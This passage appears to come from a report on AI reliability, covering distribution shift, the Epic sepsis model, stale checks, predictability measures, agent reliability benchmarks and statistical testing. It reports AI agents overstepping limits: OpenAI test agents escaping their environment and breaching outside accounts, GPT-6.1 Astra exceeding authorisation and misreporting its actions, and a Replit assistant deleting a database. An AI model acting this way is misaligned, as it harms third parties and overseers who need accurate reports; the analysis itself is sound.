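A system can leave its planned setting even if the software and its users stay the same. Suppose the assistant gets 99% of employees' claims right and 89% of self-employed people's. If one claimant in ten is self-employed, it is right 98% of the time overall. A large local employer then closes, many of its workers go freelance, and the share of self-employed claimants rises to three in ten. The assistant is now right 96% of the time. With the costs used earlier, and clerks who catch half the errors, it must be right 97.5% of the time to be worth using, so the office is now better off without it.

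The best-documented case of a system performing worse than its developer reported is a sepsis model used in American hospitals. Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes, it scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so guessing would achieve 0.5.

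Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUC of 0.63. The model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, the group for whom a warning matters most. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

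Epic and the Michigan team tested the tool on different patients and also measured different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician acted. His team used a definition closer to the one public health authorities use, and left out scores from after a clinician had stepped in. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients. Since both differences could have contributed to the drop to 0.63, we cannot tell how much was due to either.

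Later work separates them better. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined outside tests of the model and got 0.65. Results varied between sites far more than chance would explain. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for such tests, though different teams ran them with different methods.

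The cleanest comparison is in Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They applied one definition of sepsis to 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, and the original model scored between 0.65 and 0.84 across them. This is good evidence that place affects performance even when the model and the definition stay fixed, though "place" includes both how a hospital works and who its patients are.

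Epic had by then released a second version, which hospitals can tune on their own past records. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 in the same four systems, close to Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But the alert threshold at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Michigan would miss many more patients if it used Emory's threshold, and Emory would get many more alerts if it used Michigan's. Even with the right threshold for each site, only 13 to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients.

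For the second version, Epic also recommends disregarding scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet. This excluded 10 to 30% of sepsis patients from the study, depending on the site. Epic was right to state the limit, but a hospital that looks only at the AUROC will not realise how many patients that figure leaves out. All four health systems had tuned the model first, so their results are weak evidence of how it performs at a hospital that hasn't. In August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

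### Off-label use

Doctors often have good reasons to prescribe a drug *off label*, meaning for a condition or a group of patients that the regulator has not approved it for. People also use AI systems outside their planned setting, but there is frequently no written statement of what that setting is.

A clerk who has found the assistant good at rent claims may try it on a disability appeal. His months of good results are evidence of how well it handles rent claims, but the appeal is a different task. The more often the assistant has been right, the less likely he is to ask whether the new task is different.

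A buyer can use a system beyond its planned use without knowing it. According to Singh, Epic trained its first sepsis model to predict cases that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them. Hospitals wanted warnings about the cases their clinicians would otherwise miss. The two purposes share a name, but a model that serves the first well may add little to the second.

Off-label use can still be justified if the person collects evidence for the new task, in proportion to the stakes. If the clerk asks the assistant to shorten a notice about opening hours, he can check the result by reading it. For appeals, he could test it on thirty old cases whose outcomes he knows, and stop if it makes a few bad mistakes. Finding no mistakes would be weaker evidence than it sounds, since a system that is wrong 5% of the time has about a one in five chance of making none in thirty cases. The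 city can read the logs to see which tasks its clerks have added, then either test those tasks or block them. If it blocks a task without offering an alternative, clerks may turn to a chatbot on their phones, where the city has no logs.

### Checks that go out of date

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) describes an AI agent that helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The record of the successful check stays in the agent's *context*, the text from which it works out its next step. That record is still true of the old draft, but it doesn't justify submitting the new one. The paper takes its title from Magritte's painting of a pipe, because a message that the form is ready is likewise only a representation.

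They turn this into exact rules for when a system may act on a message. The rules refer to a *trace*, a chronological record of events, and separate two questions.

The message's claim, "This draft is ready", is reliable only if it follows from accepted knowledge of the domain, from the system's sources, and from the messages in its context, and none of these also supports the opposite. The message must actually assert the claim, and a source must support it.

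The other question is whether the system may act on the claim. It may do so only if the evidence is *current*, meaning that no later event in the trace has invalidated it. The system must also have any authority the action requires, such as Oma's confirmation of the draft, and the policy must allow the change the action would make in the world.

In the worked example, the agent may mark the first draft ready because the checks of the photograph and the form are current and Oma has confirmed the draft. Given the same context, a neural network can just as well output that a second version is ready. The rules reject this claim because neither the sources nor the domain knowledge supports it. After the edit, they reject another attempt to mark the second version ready because the old check of the form is stale and Oma has not confirmed the new text.

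The benefits office has the same problem. If the assistant checks a claimant's income on Monday and she uploads a new payslip on Tuesday, it must check again before paying her on Wednesday. Software can enforce this only if someone has listed which events cancel which checks. Alglave and Cousot leave that list, the domain knowledge and the policy to whoever builds the application. If the office forgets that a change of address affects rent support, the software will treat the old check as current without violating any formal guarantee.

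Some changes never reach the trace. For example, a claimant may lose her job and tell nobody. For such cases, Alglave and Cousot propose a cautious guard, which approves an action only if it would be acceptable in every situation that fits what the software can observe. If two situations look identical to the software but the action is acceptable in only one, the guard has to refuse it in both. The office could avoid some of these refusals by paying for better information, such as a live feed of payroll data, but it would have to decide whether fewer refusals were worth the cost and the intrusion.

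The system itself can change too. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, the technician follows it and does the wrong thing, and no single component seems to have failed. They conclude that a claim of reliability requires measurements of the exact configuration in use. The developer may update the benefits office's model on its own schedule, but the 98% applies to the version the office tested, so the office needs at least a promise that the developer will announce changes.

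### Agents that exceed their task

In the cases so far, people or events took the system outside its planned setting, but an agent can also leave it through its own actions. Suppose a claim lacks a payslip, and the assistant emails the claimant's employer to ask for one. It gets the payslip and works out the right amount, but it has also told her employer, without authorisation, that she is claiming benefits. Listing only the types of claim the assistant may receive does not rule this out, so an agent's setting also has to list the actions it may take.

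In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents when they went beyond the test environment while working on their assignment. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, they compromised outside accounts and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The loss fell on a company outside the test. It is unclear how far the incident applies to everyday products. Pan and colleagues note that in such incidents the developers had reduced or switched off the usual safeguards. They also warn against estimating failure rates from incident stories, because nobody has recorded how many similar runs went well. The incident does show that a test environment is also a planned setting, and that agents can leave one their developer thought was closed.

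Two months later, the same concern led OpenAI to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October 2026. It decided this in late September after internal tests, as Rai reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking back with them, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". OpenAI gave no new date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*.

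The model had meanwhile become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI had made the model less likely to stop before completing a task, and that Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within limits. This is plausible, since an agent that tries harder to get round obstacles will sometimes treat a missing permission as one. The evidence is thin, because it consists of press accounts of a company's own tests, without failure rates. Still, it suggests that deployers take a risk if they switch to a newer model because it completes more tasks. The new model might complete them by doing things that the old one would have stopped to ask about.

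Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior employee's: which tools it may use, what it must never do, and when it has to stop and ask. They do not expect the description to be enough, so they also recommend separate software that checks each action against it and that the agent cannot switch off. In the benefits office, that software would have blocked the email to the employer, however useful the payslip was.

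### Models without a stated purpose

Many current systems run on general-purpose models, which can summarise a lease, write a program and explain a tax form. The AI Act describes systems built on these models as having "the capability to serve a variety of purposes". One might therefore object that a planned setting only makes sense for older, single-task software. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list its uses in advance, and customers pay for it because it can handle requests that nobody listed. If justified reliance required a stated setting, people could never justifiably rely on these models for anything new, yet they get useful results from them every day.

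The usual reply is that a deployer can specify the setting even when the developer can't, because a deployer relies on a model for particular tasks. The city relies on its assistant for rent claims, and it can specify which claims, clerks and rules are involved. It can do this better than the developer can, because the instructions, the case files and the clerks' screen are its own.

Pan and colleagues mention a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the Australian government, which contained references to works that do not exist and an invented quotation from a court, apparently produced by AI. A firm that uses a general-purpose model for such a report can name the task, count every invented reference as a failure, and look up every reference before publication, all without help from the developer.

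A public chatbot is a harder test of the reply, because anyone can type anything into it. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could apply for the reduction after his trip. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The airline pointed out that another page of its website had the correct rule, but the tribunal answered that a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is right and another wrong.

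Air Canada could easily have stated a setting for its chatbot, and a question about fares would have been central to it. So the reply holds in this case, but the case also shows the reply's limits. A deployer that states a setting still has to find out whether the system works there, and even a well-tested setting is of little use to a customer who cannot tell whether his question falls inside it.

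Questions from outside the planned setting also cause errors. Suppose an airline's chatbot receives 1,000 questions, 800 about fares and baggage and 200 about visas, medicines and other matters that nobody tested. If it is right 98% of the time on the first group and 70% on the second, it gives 16 wrong answers about fares and baggage and 60 about the untested matters, so a fifth of the questions produce most of the errors. A filter that recognises three quarters of the untested questions and passes them to a person would cut those 60 errors to about 15. However, the filter would be least reliable on the questions its designers least expected, and it would also turn away some people with ordinary questions about baggage.

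The reply is weakest for a general chatbot that a developer offers directly to the public. The developer is then also the deployer, and its stated purpose is often little narrower than helping with whatever people ask, so the user has to supply the setting. She can do that for something she asks often and can check, such as converting a recipe for more guests, but not for a single question about whether two medicines are safe together, because she has no earlier answers to compare and no way to check this one short of asking a pharmacist. To that extent the objection is right, since reliance on such a chatbot is justified only for kinds of question that someone has tested. The developer could do some of this testing for her. Its logs record what people ask most, and it could publish error rates for those kinds of question so that she could see whether hers was among them.

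## Predictable performance and how it is measured

If an airline publishes its chatbot's error rate for questions about visas, a customer learns how often it is wrong, but not whether it is wrong about her own visa. Systems with the same error rate can also differ in whether people can learn to recognise the questions that cause errors.

### Six cars with the same average

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six imaginary systems, A to F, that drive cars. All six score 62.5% on average across roads that vary in how winding and how foggy they are. System A's success depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, so a passenger can check the map before deciding whether to get in. For B she needs to know only how foggy the road is, and for C or D she needs to know both. The failures of E and F follow no simple pattern with bends or fog, so she has little more than the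 average to help her predict how a given trip will go.

Suppose the benefits office can choose between two assistants that each get 90 claims in 100 right. The first is wrong on every claim from self-employed people, which are a tenth of the total, and right on all the others. The second makes mistakes that nobody can foresee. As before, a correct decision is worth $100, a wrong one costs $1,900, and a clerk working alone is worth $70 a claim. With the first assistant, the office can give self-employed people's claims to a clerk and send out the other drafts unread, which yields 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 70 = $97 a claim. Sending out the second assistant's drafts unread would yield 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,900 = −$100 a claim, so the office should leave it unused and keep the clerk's $70. Knowing where the first assistant fails is therefore worth $27 a claim.

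### Defining predictability

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines a system's *unpredictability*, Q, as the error that remains when someone forecasts its results as well as they can. For a system that has no memory of earlier tasks, the definition is

Q = min E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ], taking the minimum over all p̂ in F

V is the result that someone wants to forecast, such as whether an answer will be correct, and v is the actual result. The predictor p̂ gives a probability for V based on information about the task i, the system s and the user u. S is a penalty for the gap between the forecast and the actual result, and E is the average over tasks. F is the set of predictors that are feasible given limits on data, time and computing power.

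A common penalty is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Suppose a system succeeds on 70% of its tasks and nothing about a task helps predict the result. The best forecast is then always 0.7, and the average penalty is 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21. If the system instead succeeds on every task in English and fails on all the others, a predictor given the task's language can reduce the penalty to zero.

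Because the definition includes F, a system is predictable only relative to someone's means. A developer with a million logged drafts might find a complicated pattern in the assistant's errors. A clerk with a few minutes per draft can use only a pattern simple enough to remember, and a claimant who has seen one letter can forecast almost nothing.

Making a system simpler does not necessarily make its failures easier to predict. An assistant that approves every claim is very simple, and anyone can predict its next decision. But to predict which approvals will be wrong, someone has to work out which claims should be rejected.

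The paper calls the system that does the work the *base* system, and whatever forecasts its success the *alt* system. The alt system only has to predict whether the base system's draft will be right, not produce a draft itself or predict what the draft will contain. It can use information that the base system lacks, such as how other systems did on similar claims. A forecast made beforehand doesn't require running the base system, but one made afterwards is easier because the output can be inspected.

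The alt system can be a person, the base system itself reporting how confident it is, or a separate program that developers train on records of past successes and failures. If the predictions are good, a deployer can use an unreliable base system safely by restricting it to tasks where the alt system predicts success. The deployer can then find an operating envelope by testing instead of taking it from the designer's description.

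### How well separate predictors work

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes early experiments that show what such predictors can do, though the systems tested are now old. In the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in simulated navigation, researchers forecast which agents would complete which tasks. Using the average success rate of all agents gave a Brier score of 0.248 (lower is better), and using each agent's own average gave 0.176. A model that also used the size, distance and position of the reward reached 0.154. Information about the agent therefore improved the forecasts more than information about the task did.

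Another experiment used four versions of the language model GPT-3 on data-cleaning jobs. A small program forecast their success from features of the job and the model. By rejecting every job with a forecast chance of success below 1%, the researchers avoided 46% of the failures, lost only 1.5% of the correct answers, and raised accuracy on the remaining jobs from 55.2% to 69.2%. The models' own confidence predicted success slightly better, but measuring it required running the model on every job.

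Newer work makes forecasts for coding agents, whose tasks take many steps. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, borrow a method from the design of school exams called item response theory. It gives each agent i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty βⱼ, and sets the probability of success to

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of completing it, and one more unit of ability raises this to 73%. Researchers normally need many agents to try a task before they can estimate its difficulty. Ge and colleagues instead estimate the difficulty of an untried task from features that a language model grades, such as how much specialist knowledge the task needs and how easily someone can verify the result.

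One test of the method used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from software projects. On tasks the predictor had not seen, its AUROC was 0.841, which means that a randomly chosen success got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure about 84% of the time. Forecasts based on each agent's average record scored 0.718. However, the predictor had access to the reference solution and the tests that graded the work, which are not available when someone needs the work done. With only the problem description, it scored 0.786.

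On benchmarks from which the predictor had learned nothing, the figures fell to between 0.67 and 0.74, but were still above the 0.57 to 0.64 of a forecast based on each model's average. This is a serious limit, because a deployer most needs a forecast when trying a system on a new kind of task. The predictor may also have learned some things about the benchmark rather than the work. Ge and colleagues note that the tests often check things the problem description does not mention.

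A more ambitious approach describes every task on the same scales. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduces 18 scales, each measuring one kind of demand that a task makes, and rubrics for scoring any test question on them. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* applies the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. If a model's record shows which demands it can meet, and someone has scored a new task on the scales, a predictor can forecast the model's success on that task even if it resembles nothing in the record. The benefits office could use the scales to compare the demands of an appeal with those of a routine claim.

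A subject label is a poor guide to how well an AI system will perform a particular task. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), language models estimated probabilities for a range of questions without seeing worked examples. Their performance varied widely even between questions about the same dataset, so subject expertise did not explain the variation. An assistant that estimates claimants' incomes well may therefore be bad at estimating which claimants will move house. The models' own ratings of their skill at a task were also comparatively unreliable.

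### Hard tasks and bad runs

A predictor can have an excellent AUROC and still be useless for deciding whether to interrupt an agent. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two software tasks that one agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor could get an excellent AUROC on these runs without looking at what the agent is doing, by giving every run of the easier task a 10% risk of failure and every run of the harder one a 90% risk.

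Ten failures and ten successes make 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 81 pairs, the failure comes from the harder task and the success from the easier one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In one pair, the failure comes from the easier task and the success from the harder one, so the predictor ranks them incorrectly. In the remaining 18 pairs, both runs come from the same task and the predictor gives them the same risk, so each pair counts as half a correct ranking. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.9, but among runs of the same task it is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

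Researchers usually report the AUROC for all tasks together. In two large collections of agent runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that more than 99.93% of the pairs of successful and failed runs compared in that figure came from different tasks. In another collection, a predictor that used only each task's failure rate reached 0.945, higher than most published monitors achieve. Monitors that used the first few steps of a run scored only 0.50 to 0.55 when comparing runs of the same task. By the twentieth step, the score had risen to 0.65 in one collection but remained at chance in another.

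An early monitor would need to score an estimated 0.84 to 0.93, roughly, before stopping bad runs helped an agent solve more tasks on a fixed budget. That threshold applies when the goal is to save computing costs. An office that could prevent a wrong payment by stopping a run might accept many more false alarms. But a monitor that scores 0.50 provides no information, however many false alarms the office accepts, so for now the office would do better to decide in advance which claims go to a clerk.

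### What people expect to be hard

Most people who rely on an AI system can predict its errors only from their own sense of which tasks are difficult. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou and colleagues tested how useful this sense is with GPT and LLaMA language models. On average, tasks that people judged harder were also harder for the models. But larger models also made errors on tasks that people found easy, and people were poor at spotting wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues proposed, among other remedies, penalising models more heavily in training for errors on easy tasks.

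Those models are several generations old, but later work has confirmed that a task's difficulty for people is, on average, a good guide to its difficulty for AI systems. Ge and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Liu and others in which difficulty for AI systems rose linearly with the logarithm of the time people needed. One of the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used covers 17 models in ten fields, and its designers sorted the tasks into three levels of difficulty. Agents failed on 31% of runs at the lowest level, 71% at the middle one and 96% at the highest.

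The ordering is what a person would expect, but a failure rate of 31% on the easiest tasks means that looking easy is not enough reason to rely on an agent for a task. The designers also had specialist knowledge of the tasks, which a user may lack. A claimant who asks whether a weekend job affects her rent support may think the question is simple, when the answer depends on three rules.

### Four dimensions of reliability

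*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how an agent behaves across repeated runs and varied conditions. Its four dimensions of reliability come from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long considered more than average performance.

| Dimension | Question | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Results, actions, and use of time and money |
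| Robustness | Does it cope with changes that should not matter? | Accuracy after tool failures, changes of format and rewording |
| Predictability | Does its confidence indicate whether it succeeded? | Calibration, discrimination and Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Share of tasks without a violation, and severity of violations |

They use "predictability" more narrowly than *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* does, since the only predictor they consider is the agent itself. They also leave out deliberate attacks, so a good score is not evidence that an agent resists repurposing.

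**Consistency.** If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its *outcome consistency* on that task is (2p − 1)². This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that solves a task in 80% of runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 on that task. The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks.

Outcome consistency can distinguish between agents with the same accuracy. An agent that always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 has an accuracy of 60% and an outcome consistency of 1. One that solves each task in 60% of its runs is equally accurate, but its consistency is 0.04. With only a few runs per task, the formula overstates consistency. If an agent solves a task half the time, five runs will produce an average score of 0.2 instead of 0, because chance tends to produce more of one outcome than the other in so few runs, and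 the formula counts that imbalance as consistency.

Inconsistency matters most when a job requires several successes in a row. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, it has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of succeeding five times in a row and a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. A programmer who can test five attempts and keep the best one needs only one success, but a claimant whose rent depends on five monthly payments needs all five. If the agent instead always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, it has a 90% chance of succeeding five times in a row on a randomly chosen task.

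Rabanser and colleagues also compare the actions an agent takes in each run. Suppose the benefits assistant reads the file, looks up the rule, computes the amount and writes the draft in one run, but looks up the rule before reading the file in another. Both runs have the same mix of actions, so the assistant's consistency on that measure is 1. Turning one four-step sequence into the other takes two edits, so its consistency of order is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The order may matter to an auditor who has to follow the assistant's steps, but probably not to the claimant.

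The **robustness** score is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. If the assistant gets 80% of claims right, but 72% when claimants word the same facts differently, its robustness to rewording is 0.9. Because the score is a ratio, an inaccurate agent still scores 1 if its accuracy stays the same under changed conditions.

**Safety.** Each task in which an agent breaks a rule gets a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those tasks. Violations count even when the agent reaches the right result, for example when it changes the correct booking without checking who the caller is.

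Multiplying frequency by severity can give the same score to two agents that few deployers would consider equally acceptable. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, and so does one that commits a grave violation, such as deleting a database, in 1% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues partly guard against this by reporting severe violations separately and by keeping safety out of their overall score, so that high scores on other measures don't obscure rare disasters.

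They believe such measurements could have given warning of several public failures, including one in which a coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. This is plausible, but it is a hindsight judgement, because nobody had run these tests on the product beforehand.

### Calibration and discrimination

A clerk can save a lot of work if he can use the assistant's confidence to decide which drafts to check. He might want either of two properties for this, and an assistant can have one without the other.

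*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. If a well-calibrated assistant assigns 80% confidence to each draft in a set, 80% of those drafts are right. Rabanser and colleagues measure calibration by sorting tasks into groups of similar confidence and finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. They average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight, and subtract the result from 1.

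*Discrimination* is the ability to rank successes above failures. They measure it as the AUROC of the agent's stated confidence.

Suppose two assistants each get 70 of 100 drafts right. The first reports 70% confidence for every draft. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the 30 wrong drafts. The second reports 99% for every correct draft and 95% for every wrong one. Its calibration is poor, because its average confidence is about 28 points too high, but its discrimination is perfect. A clerk who discovers this pattern can find every error by checking the drafts rated below 97%.

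The Brier score combines both properties, and Rabanser and colleagues use it for the predictability dimension as a whole. They subtract the average penalty from 1, so a higher score is better. The cautious assistant gets 1 − 0.21 = 0.79. The boastful one gets about 0.73, almost entirely because of the 30 wrong drafts it gave 95% confidence, even though it would save the clerk far more work.

The ranking is right for someone who takes the numbers at face value. A claimant who reads "95% sure" will act on it, and has no past answers from which to learn that 95% means wrong. An office with a record of results can correct the scale, but it cannot use the numbers to tell likely right answers from likely wrong ones if they never reflected that difference. Calibration therefore matters more to a one-time user, and discrimination matters more to a deployer that keeps records. *Predicting Language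 Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* reports that real models gave poorly calibrated probabilities but were more accurate when those probabilities were more extreme, so the numbers still helped to decide when to disregard the model.

### What the tests of fifteen models found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and developers have released stronger models since. Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and can change bookings and issue refunds.

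The evaluation used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Every agent attempted every task five times. Further runs used five rewordings of each task, tool failures on a fifth of the calls, and changes to data formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

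Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. One suggested reason is that the airline booking system in τ-bench allows only a limited range of actions, while an agent on the open web, as in GAIA, can go wrong in many more ways.

Consistency was the weakest point. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, even though the researchers had turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output wherever the settings allowed it. The agents chose similar kinds of action each time but in varying order, and on GAIA the amount of computing power they used varied greatly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

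Most agents coped well with tool failures and changes of format, but many did worse when someone merely reworded the task. The effect was stronger on GAIA than on τ-bench. Sensitivity to wording matters for public services because an office can standardise its data but not the way claimants write. Rabanser and colleagues note that they tried only some of the changes an agent would meet in use, so the good results for tool failures call for some caution.

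Calibration improved clearly in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stagnated and in some recent models got worse. The detailed τ-bench plots, however, show that all the agents were severely overconfident and that only the newer Claude models improved even modestly. For most models, setting aside the tasks with the lowest confidence raised accuracy no more than setting aside tasks at random would have. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better. With 26 tasks, a few chance results can change these figures substantially.

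Rule-breaking declined markedly, and the most capable models from each company broke the fewest rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench, and severe violations were rare. These results depend on the judgement of GPT-4o, which is older than most of the models it judged. Rabanser and colleagues list the use of a model as judge as a limitation.

Errors in the benchmark also affected the scores. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set of 50 tasks with the corrected 26, the agents' predictability scores improved more than any other measure except accuracy. An agent that correctly says it solved a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. The benefits office would have the same problem if it graded the assistant against old decisions without first checking that they were right.

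### Whether capability is enough

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from capability, because current agents are far from perfect and two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept that a perfect agent would not need the separate measurement, since an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and is also perfectly calibrated if it always claims to be certain.

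Their own formulas support the objection more than this reply suggests, because they imply that inconsistency starts to disappear well before an agent becomes perfect. An agent with average accuracy a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². At 70% accuracy the score can be anywhere from 0.16 to 1, but at 90% it is at least 0.64, and at 99% it is at least 0.96.

Accuracy also affects the scores for confidence. If an agent always reports 100% confidence, its calibration score and its Brier score both equal its accuracy. Solving more tasks could raise both scores from 0.6 to 0.9 without the agent getting any better at noticing its mistakes. This may account for part of the improvement in calibration, and would be consistent with the lack of progress in discrimination on GAIA. It can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA, so its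 stated confidence must have changed too.

But the objection fails for the remaining measures. An agent can get the right result while breaking a rule, for example by skipping an identity check for a caller who happens to be genuine. High accuracy on a fixed set of tasks doesn't show how the system will perform when people phrase those tasks differently. Even a 99% accurate assistant makes some mistakes, and clerks can find them without rereading everything only if the assistant's confidence or a separate predictor points to them.

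### Systems that always fail

Conversely, a useless system can score very well on these measures. An agent that fails every time has an outcome consistency of (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1. If it reports 0% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, and if it never acts, it breaks no rules. In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, unpredictability is also zero for a system that always fails, just as it is for one that always succeeds.

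The paper concludes that people should weigh predictability against average success. In the Animal-AI Olympics, for example, the entrant Sparklemotion was more accurate than Juohmaru but much less predictable, so some users might reasonably prefer Juohmaru. Another method is to find the largest set of tasks on which a system meets a required success rate and a predictor forecasts its results accurately enough. If a system always fails, no task qualifies, however good the forecasts are.

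The calculation for the benefits office gives the same result without any special rule. For rent claims, the office should use neither the assistant that always fails nor the one that is right 90% of the time but makes unpredictable mistakes, so with either one it still gets $70 a claim from its clerks. For sorting letters, where a correct result is worth $3 and a wrong one costs $2, the 90% assistant gains 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 2 = $2.50 a letter. Sorting by hand gains only $1, so the office should use the assistant even though it cannot tell which letters the assistant will missort.

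## How much testing supports a claim of reliability

The benefits office's figure of 98% comes from a test on 2,000 old claims, which means the assistant got about 40 wrong. Its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 97.3% to 98.6%. It has to reach 97.5% to be worth using with a clerk checking it, so even with errors this common, 2,000 claims leave some doubt about whether it is accurate enough. Measuring the rate of errors that almost never happen takes far more cases.

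### The rule of three

Take a payment that goes to the wrong person's bank account. Suppose the city will let the assistant issue payments only if this happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. If f is the true failure rate, the chance that n independent cases all go well is (1 − f)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n clean cases can work out how high f would have to be to make such a run surprising. By convention, a result is surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening, so the limit is the value of f for which

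(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is almost exactly −f, so

f ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After n cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The office therefore needs 30,000 cases without a failure, which is more than seven months of its work. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the office needs 46,000. If the clerk tries the assistant on thirty old appeals and finds no mistakes, that shows only that its error rate on appeals is probably below 10%.

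If one case fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the office needs 47,000 cases to support the same claim. With two failures, the bound is about 6.3/n and the office needs 63,000 cases. It can't discard a failure and restart the count unless it has found and removed the cause.

### How far driverless cars have to drive

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show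 the same for injuries.

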